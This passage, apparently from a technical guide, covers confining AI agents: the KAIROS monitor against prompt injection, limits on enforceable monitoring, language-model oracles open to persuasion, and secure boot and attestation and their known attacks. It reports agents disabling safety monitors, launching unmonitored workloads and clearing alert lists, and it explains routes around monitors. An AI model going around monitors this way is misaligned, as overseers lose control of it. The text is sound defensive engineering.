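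| Separate hardware | People with physical access or control of its software | Memory as bytes, often at intervals | Equipment and specialist engineering | When the agent manages the hosts, or a failure would be very costly |

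## Make every action pass the monitor

A monitor will miss any action that reaches the outside world by a route it doesn't cover, even if the agent cannot change the layer where the monitor runs. Engineers often leave such a route open by putting the check inside a single tool. For example, a harness might give an agent a shell and a file tool that refuses to write outside the project folder. Even if the agent cannot alter the check and the check works correctly, a shell command can write outside the folder without calling the file tool. This happened with Gemini CLI in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

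The engineer could add another check to the shell, but it would have to work out what a command will do from its text, which may be only the name of a script that the agent wrote a minute earlier. The script can start a compiler, a package installer or a program in another language, each with its own way of writing files. The number of ways to write files grows whenever someone installs new software. Schneider described the same difficulty in *Enforceable Security Policies* in 2000, using a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of sending covers every way to send, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target" (the monitored program).

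It is easier to guard a boundary that all these routes have to cross. A program in a virtual machine can affect the outside only through the connections the host provides, such as a shared folder and a network link. The monitor has only a few of these to check, whatever runs inside, and adding a tool does not create another connection. The drawback is the semantic gap: at the boundary, a tool call named "pay invoice" has become bytes being sent to an address.

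### Three channels out of a small machine

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) describe a reference monitor for such a boundary in *KAIROS*. It works with any coding agent, including a closed-source one, because it requires no changes to the agent. They designed it mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A misled agent might use only permissions it legitimately has, so isolating it in a virtual machine is not enough. Something must also determine which of its actions may take effect outside.

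The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The researchers treat the model, its tools, its memory and every process it starts as a single untrusted unit with three channels to the outside.

The file channel leads to the project folder, which stays on the host. The agent sees the original folder, which is read-only, merged with a layer on top that collects the agent's changes. A program on the host carries out every operation on this folder. The monitor ignores the virtual machine's other files, such as installed tools and temporary data, because changes to them have no effect outside the machine.

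On the network channel, a firewall rule redirects all outgoing connections to a proxy, a program that relays traffic. A certificate preinstalled in the virtual machine makes programs inside accept the proxy as the far end of an encrypted connection, so the proxy can read what they send and re-encrypt it for the real destination. This works with whatever encryption library the agent uses, whereas AgentSight has to hook into a particular one.

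The control channel is the agent's terminal. It carries the user's task in and the agent's answer out. KAIROS does not hold back the answer.

A tool call and a script that do the same thing produce the same event on these channels.

### Release, refuse or defer

The monitor can release an action that would have an effect outside, refuse it or defer the decision. The operator (the person who deploys the monitor) first writes a short policy file that lists trusted sources, sensitive data, and the destinations that may receive such data. If one of the operator's rules forbids the action, the monitor refuses it. Otherwise it checks whether the values that steer the action, such as a recipient, an address or a command, came from a trusted source, and whether the destination may receive the data. It releases the action if both checks succeed and defers it if either fails. For example, the agent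 can immediately send public data to a web address in the user's task, but the monitor will defer the same request if the agent found the address in an email.

Nobody can trace a value through the inside of a language model, so KAIROS compares the values that go in with those that come out. It keeps a list of the values the agent has received from trusted sources and looks for a match, ignoring capitalization and spaces. It also searches outgoing data for pieces of sensitive files, which would catch a private key inside a web address. A file that the agent writes inherits the restrictions on everything the agent had already read, so the agent can't remove a value's restrictions by saving it and reading it back.

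Most monitors can only allow or block an action. Hempel and colleagues added deferral, and they explain why with an example. Alice asks her agent to set up a software project, and it follows a guide written by an attacker, Eve. The guide tells the agent to install a hook, in this case a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the project (a commit). Many honest guides do the same, so a monitor that blocks all such hooks will break ordinary work. But if it allows this one, Eve's script stays in the project.

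KAIROS defers the decision and stages the hook, so the hook exists in the layer of changes but not in the real folder. The agent then commits its work, which runs the hook, and the hook tries to send Alice's private key to Eve. The policy blocks that request. The deferred hook then goes to what the researchers call the decision oracle, which may be a person, another program or, by default, a language model. Because the record now includes the attempted theft, the oracle discards the hook.

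Network requests are harder to hold than file changes. If a request changes something on another server and the agent only needs confirmation that it succeeded, the proxy can hold the request and return a stand-in reply. But if a request fetches a page, the agent needs the actual page to continue, so the oracle has to decide before the proxy sends the request, without any later evidence.

The agent's actions after a deferral may depend on the deferred action, so KAIROS groups them with it and commits or discards them all together. The prototype can keep only one such group open. It must commit or discard that group before it can hold another action, and also when the task ends. After a refusal, the monitor tells the agent what it withheld and that the rest of the task still stands. Otherwise the agent would continue as if the action had happened, because KAIROS can undo changes to files but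 not the agent's memory of them.

### Three guarantees and what they assume

The design provides three guarantees, which Hempel and colleagues together call confinement:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- Nobody outside can ever observe an effect that the monitor refused.

These guarantees hold whether the agent is misled, misaligned or mistaken, and however poor the oracle's judgement is. But they don't ensure that the monitor releases the right actions. The researchers call that separate problem authorization, which they measure but don't guarantee.

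Confinement itself assumes that the host and the monitor work correctly and are out of the attacker's reach. It also assumes that the company providing the model does not cooperate with the attacker, because KAIROS decrypts and logs the traffic to that company but always lets it through. An operator who runs the model inside the virtual machine can drop the last assumption.

The remaining assumption, that no other channels exist, is probably the easiest to break by accident, for instance when a colleague connects another shared folder to save some copying. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed that a network service an agent is allowed to use is part of the boundary. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that such workloads can still reach. It now runs high-risk model code in virtual machines,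 with separate network controls around the virtual machine and in the surrounding cluster, and has added controls to keep workloads from changing their own network boundary.

Hempel and colleagues also do not consider escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels (signals hidden in, for example, the timing of requests), attacks that only stop the system from working, or harm done by the text of the agent's answer.

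### How well it worked

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 cases in which the agent reads something containing an attacker's instructions. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle. CaMeL and Progent are defences that work inside the agent's framework. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything untrusted, while Progent has a language model derive rules for tool calls from the task. In the strict setting, KAIROS refuses everything it would otherwise defer.

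| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| KAIROS, strict | No measurable difference from KAIROS | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

KAIROS reduced the number of successful attacks from about 296 to about 17. Without an attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with KAIROS, compared with 82.7% undefended. That difference is about two tasks in a single run, which is too small to show that the monitor helped, but the monitor did no measurable harm. Task completion improved more under attack, probably because an agent that follows an injected instruction often abandons the user's task, and the notice after a refusal prompts it to resume that task.

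In the strict setting, the policy alone stops the attacks but halves the number of tasks the agent completes. Adding deferral and the oracle restores the lost completions.

The results were worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent has to keep changing its plan. Attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time, compared with a published figure of 37.8% for an undefended agent, but the agent completed 37.1% of tasks under attack instead of 55.5%. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their success rate, while those with two or more kept 62%, and long jobs are likely to have many holds.

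Another benchmark, AutoDojo, uses a language model as an adaptive attacker that rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. Its attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases against KAIROS, 7.7% against Progent and 52.4% with no defence. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked. Someone who knew the policy and the oracle could do better, so Hempel and colleagues treat 8.8% as a lower bound.

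None of these tests used the real boundary. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, without a virtual machine, so the researchers wrote an adapter that turned each tool call into an event. The monitor therefore received every tool's name and arguments. In practice it would receive only file operations and requests, so it would have to defer more often, and the oracle would have less information. On the other hand, an operator could add rules that forbid actions, which the test policies lacked. The percentages are fair evidence for the method of deciding, but the case for confinement rests on the design because the benchmarks did not attack it.

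### What it costs

The researchers did time the real file and network channels. They created, wrote, saved, read and deleted a small file 200 times, and repeated the whole test three times. Each cycle of five operations took 9.62 ms longer through the monitor, or about 1.9 ms per operation. A network request took about 1.2 ms longer. For an overnight job with 5,000 file operations and 300 requests, that adds

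5,000 × 1.9 ms + 300 × 1.2 ms = 9.5 s + 0.36 s ≈ 10 s.

This is very little in a job that lasts for hours, but a large build with 500,000 operations in the shared folder would take about 16 minutes longer. An engineer could avoid most of that by building on the virtual machine's own disk, which the monitor does not check, and copying only the result to the shared folder.

Consulting the oracle adds more overhead, increasing the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) by 17.7% in ordinary runs and by 33.6% under attack. The ten seconds also do not include the time spent waiting for the oracle's answers.

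### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor through which every action passes still cannot enforce every rule. Schneider studied monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Formally, a rule *P* is a safety property if every run *σ* that breaks it has a finite opening part *σ′* that no continuation can repair:

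¬*P*(*σ*) ⇒ there is a finite prefix *σ′* of *σ* such that ¬*P*(*τ*) for every run *τ* that begins with *σ′*.

For example, the monitor needs just two states to enforce the rule against sending after reading a file. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. In that state, it stops the program at any attempt to send.

This limit exists because the monitor's decisions can depend only on what the program has done so far. Suppose a run breaks the rule now but might comply later. If the monitor lets it continue, the program may end with the rule still broken, but stopping it may destroy a run that would have complied. One such rule is "Whoever pays must eventually receive the service." A monitor can keep a seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it can't make the seller deliver.

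A monitor also cannot enforce rules about information, because it observes only one run, and whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different. A monitor meant to prevent leaks therefore enforces a stricter rule, such as no sending after reading, which also blocks harmless messages.

Schneider also found safety properties that no such monitor can enforce. One is a limit in seconds on how long a user may wait, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, accounts for this by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

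A monitor that can hold actions and release them later can enforce more rules than one that can only stop the agent. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that suppress an action, let the program continue as if it had succeeded, and carry it out once the whole sequence turns out to be valid. They compare this with a database transaction, in which no change takes effect until all of them do. Suppose every change to a company's website must be followed by a successful test. A monitor that can only stop the agent has to block the change at once, because an untested change breaks the rule. A monitor that can hold actions keeps the change back until the test succeeds and then releases both.

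Ligatti and colleagues proved that such monitors can enforce renewal properties, provided that a program can check the property on any finite run and that doing nothing satisfies it. Under a renewal property, an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps reaching points where the run so far is valid. The monitor releases the actions it has held at each of these points. Every safety property is also a renewal property, so a monitor that can hold actions can still enforce any safety property that meets the same two conditions.

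The monitor still can't enforce some rules. Suppose an agent must eventually return every cloud computer it rents. If it always rents the next one before returning the last, it does return every computer, but there is never a moment when all of them have been returned. The monitor would hold the requests forever, waiting for that moment. Some actions can't be held at all. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email whose reply the program needs before it can continue, and KAIROS has the same difficulty with requests that fetch a page.

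The timing of a rule also matters. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to study agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted. In one example, an agent with a tool for sending messages reads an email from a stranger and then a secret. If the monitor withdraws the tool after both reads, an instruction in the email can make the agent send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. If the monitor withdraws it between the reads, the instruction can still make the agent send any private data it already had in memory. Only withdrawing the tool before the agent reads the email is safe however the model responds, assuming that each injected instruction causes a single call.

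Dongol also compares approving a tool with approving an exact message. If Alice approves the use of the sending tool, an injected instruction can use up her approval to send something else. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who times the replies may still learn whether a private value equals the message she approved. The difference matters in practice because many agents ask users to approve a tool but not its arguments.

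The proofs do not cover agents whose model chooses every step as it goes, which includes most coding agents. Dongol also notes that a monitor that denies every call trivially meets his definition of security, so someone has to check separately whether the agent still completes its tasks. The strict setting of KAIROS has a mild form of this problem.

### When the monitor is itself an AI model

KAIROS uses a language model as its oracle because a language model can judge actions that no written rule covers. The agent can't change the oracle's program or settings, but the oracle has to read text that the agent or an attacker wrote. That text can contain arguments for releasing the action or instructions to release it. Isolating the oracle doesn't prevent this, because the oracle still needs the text to judge the action.

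Hempel and colleagues respond by limiting what a mistaken oracle can do. The oracle decides only on actions the policy has deferred, and it cannot reverse a refusal. In the AgentDojo tests, the policy released 83% of actions by itself in ordinary runs and 72% under attack. The oracle has no tools, so an attacker who persuades it gains only the release of the deferred action. If the oracle's answer makes no sense or the call to it fails, the monitor refuses the action.

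The researchers also chose the oracle's inputs carefully. It receives the user's task, the policy, the record of events and the untrusted text, which is marked as data. It also receives a plain statement of where each value came from, such as that an account number came from a file rather than the user's message. The researchers avoided the label "untrusted" because a language model tends to treat it as a verdict. In ordinary runs, the oracle wrongly refused only one action, and under attack it refused more than half of the actions it received.

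These limits are only as strong as the operator's rules, because an attacker who persuades the oracle can get any deferred action released unless a rule forbids it. An operator should use rules to forbid the few actions that must never happen, such as deleting a project's history, and leave only the doubtful cases to the oracle.

The attacks that still succeeded in the adaptive test involved tasks where the user delegates decisions to a document. If a user writes "do what the instructions in this file tell you", the oracle may treat an attacker's line in the file as the user's own request. This is hard to call simply a mistake, since the user did ask for the file's instructions to be followed. Hempel and colleagues suggest passing untrusted content to the oracle only in restricted forms, such as a number or a date, so that an attacker has less room to persuade it. They expect this to reduce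 the problem but not eliminate it.

The protection has a larger gap if the agent itself works against the monitor. Authorization in KAIROS assumes that the agent may follow injected instructions but does not disguise values. If the agent disguises a recipient's address, the address matches nothing on the trusted list and the monitor defers the action, which is safe enough. If it disguises a secret, the monitor may not recognize the secret and may release it to a destination that should not receive it. Only confinement still works against such an agent, so the operator would have to rely on a short list of permitted destinations.

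A person can take the oracle's place, but the number of decisions soon becomes a problem. In ordinary runs the policy deferred about 17% of actions, although some of these reach the oracle in groups. Each release covers only one action, so the same address can come up again an hour later, and someone who has approved it twenty times is unlikely to look closely the next time.

OpenAI says that Auto-Review, its model for judging actions, reviews tool calls that require elevated permissions and either blocks a risky call or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. However, a check on elevated permissions covers only the calls that someone has classed as elevated, so a harmful call that an agent can make with its ordinary permissions will not reach even an excellent reviewer.

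### Monitoring the workloads an agent launches

KAIROS needs no special arrangement for a program that the agent starts inside its virtual machine, because the program's effects leave through the same three channels. But when the agent asks a cloud platform to start a program on another machine, only that request passes the monitor. Once the monitor releases it, none of the new program's actions do. The program may itself be an agent with a shell and a network connection.

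OpenAI's AI agents exposed a gap in the company's oversight when they launched software without monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). If monitoring is a setting in the launch request, whoever writes the request decides whether the software is monitored. An agent might omit the setting by accident, for example by copying an old request that lacked it. The layer that launches the workload should therefore attach the monitor, whatever the request contains.

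In such a launch, the agent could send the launching service the program to run, the data and the size of machine it needs. The service would look up the monitoring required for this type of work in a table that the agent can't edit, and ignore any monitoring setting in the request. It would start the machine with the monitor in place and wait for the monitor's first report before handing over passwords or opening the network. The new workload would have to use the same service to launch anything else, so whatever it starts would be monitored too.

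Complete mediation also applies to launching machines. If the agent has a password that lets it start machines directly, it can bypass the launching service, just as it could use the shell to bypass the file tool. Only the launching service should have permission to start machines.

Exemptions need the same treatment. The launching service can safely exempt a weaker model, as OpenAI does in its evaluations, if it checks for itself which model the workload will use. If it accepts a line in the request marking the model as exempt, the agent can exempt itself.

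In late October, OpenAI was still developing a mechanism to end workloads that lack the required monitoring, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). Ending a workload is a useful backstop because it also catches monitors that fail after the start. But if the check runs every five minutes, an unmonitored agent may have almost five minutes to act, and an email it sends in that time can't be recalled. A launching service can prevent this gap at startup by withholding network access until the monitor reports.

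## Build a write-protected base layer

A monitor on the host stays out of the agent's reach only while the host stays unchanged. An agent that got onto the host could replace the monitor on disk or make the hypervisor start without it. A base layer is write-protected if the system above cannot modify it and changes arrive only through a separate, authorised route. Engineers build such a layer from the bottom up, because a check is worth little if a program beneath it could have altered it.

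### The first code to run

When a computer starts, one program loads the next and can check it before running it. Nothing checks the first program, so people have to rely on it. That program, together with whatever it uses to check the next one, is the root of trust.

Engineers usually put this program in read-only memory, whose contents the factory sets permanently. They also fix a public key in the chip, often by burning fuses. The maker of the next program uses the matching private key to compute a signature, a number that depends on every bit of the program. Anyone can use the public key to check whether a signature fits a program, but not to make a new signature, so the chip holds no secret that would help an intruder sign a false program.

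Storing the first program permanently in the chip protects it from all software on the machine, including an agent with full administrator rights. The operator still has to trust the chip's designer, the factory and the people who keep the private key. Nobody can fix a flaw in the program without replacing the chip, so the program should do very little.

Processors that run AI models have their own roots of trust. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, starts in its protected mode. A small security processor inside the H100 first runs code from its own read-only memory, and that code checks the signature on the security processor's firmware. On some boards, a separate chip made by Microchip checks the same firmware, so a false version would have to pass both checks. NVIDIA has published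 little about this design, so the researchers pieced it together from patents, a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, and the traffic between the driver and the GPU. Some details remain uncertain, such as which of the GPU's internal processors performs certain security functions.

### Checking each stage and recording it

In secure boot, each stage checks the signature of the next and stops if the signature is wrong. On a typical server, the firmware checks the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), and the bootloader checks the kernel. The H100 works similarly. Its driver places firmware for the GPU's control processor in ordinary memory, where the host could alter it. The security processor copies the first part of that firmware and then verifies the copy, because someone could alter the original after it was checked but before it was first used.

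Secure boot keeps unsigned software from starting, whoever put it on the disk, but it accepts anything with a valid signature. Many servers accept any operating system signed by one of a few large companies, so an intruder might install a genuine copy of Linux that lacks the monitor. An old version with a known flaw may also pass, unless the machine has a way to reject it.

Measured boot has a different purpose, which is to find out afterwards what started. Each stage computes a hash of the next stage before running it. A hash is a fixed-length number, here 32 bytes, that a standard formula computes from any input. Changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. U-Boot's *Measured Boot*, the manual of a widely used bootloader, describes hashing the components, entering the results in a security chip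 called a TPM, and keeping a log in memory for the operating system.

The TPM stores the results in registers that software cannot set directly. Software can only extend a register, which the firmware company 3mdeb (2020) describes as joining the old value to the new hash and hashing the result:

new value = *H*(old value ‖ measurement).

The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts. Suppose there are three stages, a bootloader, a kernel and a monitor, with measurements *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, and an intruder has changed the kernel:

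| Stage measured | Correct start | Start with a changed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | *R*₀ = 0 | *R*₀ = 0 |
| Bootloader | *R*₁ = *H*(*R*₀ ‖ *m*₁) | *R*₁, as before |
| Kernel | *R*₂ = *H*(*R*₁ ‖ *m*₂) | *R*₂′ = *H*(*R*₁ ‖ *m*₂′) |
| Monitor | *R*₃ = *H*(*R*₂ ‖ *m*₃) | *R*₃′ = *H*(*R*₂′ ‖ *m*₃) |

By the time the changed kernel runs, the bootloader has already recorded *m*₂′. To hide this, the kernel would have to bring the register to *R*₃. It can extend the register with any value *x*, but it needs one for which *H*(*R*₂′ ‖ *x*) = *R*₃. For a good 256-bit hash, nobody knows a better method than trying about 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) values. A computer that tried a billion billion values a second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds.

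Extending the register many times doesn't help either. The last extension has to produce *R*₃, so its input must be *R*₂ ‖ *m*₃ or a different input with the same hash, which nobody can find. The register must therefore have returned to *R*₂ first, and the same argument applies to each earlier step, back to *R*₀. Only a restart can restore *R*₀, and after a restart the bootloader measures the kernel again.

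An intruder might instead change the bootloader so that it records the correct kernel's hash while loading another kernel. But the firmware measures the bootloader before running it, so the register already differs from its expected value when the bootloader records the false hash. The only requirements are that the TPM works as designed and that the code making the first measurement does so correctly. That code therefore belongs in the root of trust.

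A final value of 32 bytes doesn't show which stage changed, so a checker needs the log as well. An intruder can edit the log, since it sits in ordinary memory, so the checker recomputes the chain from its entries and compares the result with the register. These logs can be long; strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* lists 136 measurements for a single start of a Linux computer. The measurements cover settings as well as programs. According to the documentation for systemd, the software that starts services on most Linux systems, the kernel's command line goes into a register before the kernel runs. The options on that line can turn off protections, so a correct kernel with a changed command line may be as bad as a changed kernel.

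Measured boot doesn't stop a machine with a changed kernel from starting and working normally. It reveals the change only when someone compares the values, so a base layer generally needs both procedures.

### A system image that fails when altered

The kernel in turn needs a way to check the rest of the system, including the monitor, its libraries and its settings. Linux's dm-verity component checks each block of a disk as the system reads it, as the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page explains. The disk is read-only and comes with a tree of hashes. Hashing the whole disk at every start instead would be slow and would miss changes made after startup.

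Take a system image of 1 GiB, divided into blocks of 4 KiB:

2³⁰ / 2¹² = 2¹⁸ = 262,144 data blocks.

Each data block has a hash of 32 bytes, and one block of 4,096 bytes holds 4,096 / 32 = 128 of these. The first level of the tree therefore needs 262,144 / 128 = 2,048 hash blocks. Their own hashes fill 2,048 / 128 = 16 blocks, and the hashes of those 16 fit into one top block. The tree has

2,048 + 16 + 1 = 2,065 blocks,

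or about 8 MiB, which adds 0.8% to the image. The hash of the top block (together with a salt, a fixed value mixed into each hash) is the root hash. These 32 bytes stand for the whole gigabyte.

Suppose an intruder changes data block 100,000, counting from zero, which contains part of the monitor. When the system next reads the block from the disk, the kernel computes its hash and compares it with the stored one, which is entry 32 of first-level hash block 781. The hashes differ, so the read fails and the changed code never runs. If the intruder has also updated that entry to match, the hash of block 781 changes and no longer matches entry 13 of second-level block 6. Updating entry 13 changes the hash of block 6, which is stored as entry 6 of the top block. If the intruder updates all three levels, the root hash changes and no longer matches the one the kernel received at the start.

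So the root hash has to come from somewhere the intruder cannot write. The documentation states that there is "no other authenticity beyond this point". An engineer can put the hash on the kernel's command line, if secure boot or measured boot covers that line, or have the kernel check the hash's signature. The image is then safe from anyone who can write to the disk, even someone who moves it to another computer. This protection still depends on the kernel that checks the image.

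Some options weaken the protection. With one, the kernel logs a bad block but still lets the system read it. With another, intended for slow machines, the kernel checks each block only the first time it is read, so it will catch changes made while the machine was off but not those made while it is running.

Anything that has to change, such as logs and temporary files, needs a separate disk that dm-verity does not cover. The engineer has to decide whether each item in her inventory belongs in the image or on the separate disk. If the list of people who receive alerts is part of the image, an agent can't empty it the way OpenAI's agent did on 3 October, but adding a colleague requires a new image. A reasonable compromise is to keep one permanent recipient in the image and the others in an editable file.

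### Protecting code while it runs

The checks described so far run when a program or disk block loads. Suppose a host starts correctly in January, and in March an intruder uses a kernel flaw to overwrite part of the monitor in memory. The TPM still holds the measurements from January, and dm-verity finds nothing wrong because the disk has not changed.

Processors can defend against such changes by restricting how programs use memory. They divide memory into pages, usually of 4 KiB, and a page table records whether programs may read, write to or execute each page. A common rule is that no page may be both writable and executable. An intruder then cannot overwrite existing code, because the pages that hold it are not writable, or run instructions written into a data page, because data pages are not executable.

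However, the kernel manages the page table, so an intruder who controls the kernel can change a page's permissions before writing to it. Modern processors therefore support a second table, which the hypervisor manages, and allow an access only if both tables permit it. If the hypervisor marks the pages containing the kernel's and the monitor's code as not writable, writes to them will fail even if the kernel changes its own table. The processor then hands control to the hypervisor, which can record the attempt or stop the machine.

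The hypervisor has to lock these pages before the agent starts and refuse later requests to unlock them. Kernels sometimes have good reason to add code, for instance when they load a driver, and the hypervisor can accept new code if it has a valid signature. Some programs, such as web browsers, generate code while running and need an exemption from the rule, so they don't belong in a base layer.

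Page permissions protect data less well than code. An intruder can disable the monitor without changing any instructions by raising its alarm threshold in memory. The hypervisor can lock pages of settings that stay fixed after startup, but the kernel's list of running programs changes constantly and has to stay writable. Intruders can also sometimes make existing instructions run in an unintended order. Inspection from outside, as with Livewire or the Copilot card, therefore remains useful even when the code is locked.

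These measures protect the kernel and the monitor from an agent that has gained administrator access inside a virtual machine, but they do not protect the hypervisor, because no software runs beneath it to hold a table of its permissions.

### Proving it to another machine

A remote machine's own report that it is intact is weak evidence, because an altered machine could send the same report. Remote attestation instead uses a report signed by hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual protocol. The checker sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the processor signs a report containing the nonce and a hash of the software and configuration it started with. Without the nonce, an altered machine could send a report signed before the alteration. The checker then traces the signing key back to the manufacturer through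 a chain of certificates and compares the hash with a list of approved values.

Attestation has an effect only if something depends on the result. For example, the service that launches new workloads could require a correct report before it releases passwords.

For AI models, attestation usually comes with confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and keeps the host from reading or altering it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extends the protection to its GPUs, but only in combination with one of those two. As Gu and colleagues describe it, every H100 has a unique key burned in at the factory. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive another key, which signs its reports. A program in the confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates that leads to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the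 last certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies it, and checks with NVIDIA whether any of the five has been revoked. Then it compares the report's 64 measurement records with NVIDIA's approved values.

Protection slows well-configured models only modestly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with and without protection on a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs. Well-configured models lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput when answering requests and 10% to 13% in training, while poor configurations lost 30% to 40%. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, and they assumed the system was secure.

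Confidential computing can also hinder monitoring. If the agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, the processor hides the agent's memory from any monitor on the host. An engineer who distrusts the host should instead put the monitor in the confidential machine and leave the agent in an ordinary one. Even then, as Gu and colleagues note, nothing guarantees availability, so whoever controls the host can stop the monitor at any time.

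### What attestation missed in 2025 and 2026

A report describes the software present at launch. The nonce proves that the report is new, but the measurement in it may be months old and does not include later changes to code in memory. Researchers have also found several ways reports can be false.

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server. According to SecurityWeek, it can extract keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protections, and the stolen attestation keys also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protections. *Attestable Audit* (2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged reports on Intel TDX with another small device. The processor can detect whether memory is encrypted but not whether it is current, so it accepts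 old contents as new. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the device costs under $200 and no simple software patch is feasible.

The manufacturers do not regard such attacks as failures of their products. AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that this technology is supposed to withstand physical access. How much these attacks matter depends on who might carry them out. An AI agent cannot attach a device to a server unless it gets a person to do it, so the attacks change fairly little when the agent is the threat. They matter a great deal when a company attests its own machines to an outside inspector, because the company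 has physical access to them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that guarded data centres resist such attacks better, and *Attestable Audit* recommends that a neutral third party with no reason to cheat should host the machines.

Flaws that attackers can exploit with software alone are more worrying where agents administer hosts. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one in AMD's SEV-SNP, called Fabricked. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious host could read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, and that AMD's advisory lists firmware updates. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only flaw with the same results. A checker should therefore reject attestation reports that show outdated firmware, although this works only for flaws that someone has already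 found and fixed.

A report can also be true but concern the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers research by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. None reliably prevented a client from verifying a genuine server while sending its data to a compromised one.

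Finally, the protocol requires trusting the manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that it does not prevent a manufacturer that colludes with a spy agency from issuing valid reports for a false machine. Outsiders can inspect only part of the hardware. When Gu and colleagues scanned the 4,194,304 fields through which a host can read the H100's control registers, 99.78% returned zero in protected mode. But 1,042 still returned other values, and NVIDIA has not documented what those fields do.

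### Why the base has to be small

Attestation can confirm that a machine started the approved hypervisor, but not that it is free of flaws. Someone has to analyse the hypervisor to establish that, and the effort depends heavily on its size and what it is supposed to do.

Early designers wanted a security kernel to enforce one policy over the whole system. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) uses a printer queue to show why these kernels kept gathering exceptions. The queue program has to read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. Programs at that level may not change anything at a lower one, because they might leak secrets that way, so the queue program cannot delete lower-level files after printing them. The designers therefore exempted it from the rule. With several such exemptions, proving the kernel correct no longer proves much about the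 system.

Rushby suggested imagining each component on its own computer, with only a few wires between them. His example was a device that encrypts a host computer's messages before they enter a network. One component handles the plain messages, another handles the network, and an encryption unit sits between them. The two components also have to exchange message headers unencrypted, so a second wire bypasses the encryption unit, and a small program called the censor checks what passes along it. It is acceptable for the component with the plain messages to be too large to analyse, because its output can leave only through the encryption unit or the censor. An agent whose only outside connection passes through a monitor is in much the same position.

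To save hardware, a separation kernel then puts all the components on one processor. Its sole task is to make each component's environment indistinguishable from a separate machine. The policy about who may read what stays in components like the censor. Rushby described a working separation kernel, the Secure User Environment, which the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England built for a PDP-11/34 computer. It took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. The builders kept it small by giving each component a fixed area of memory and banning direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor's protection.

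The designers also left out scheduling, so each component ran until it gave up the processor voluntarily. Rushby did not count a stalled component as a security problem in a device with a single function. It would be one in a monitored system, because an agent that never gave up the processor would keep the monitor from running. A base layer for monitoring therefore needs a timer that takes the processor back.

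Rushby's method of proof starts by cutting the permitted wires. If two components communicate through a shared object *X*, give each of them a separate copy, *X*₁ and *X*₂. If the components are then completely isolated, *X* was the only channel between them. To prove isolation, let *A*(*s*) be the part of the machine's state *s* that belongs to the agent, and *M*(*s*) the part that belongs to the monitor. Whenever the processor carries out an operation for the agent that takes the machine from state *s* to state *t*, two conditions must hold:

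*A*(*t*) = *f*(*A*(*s*)) and *M*(*t*) = *M*(*s*).

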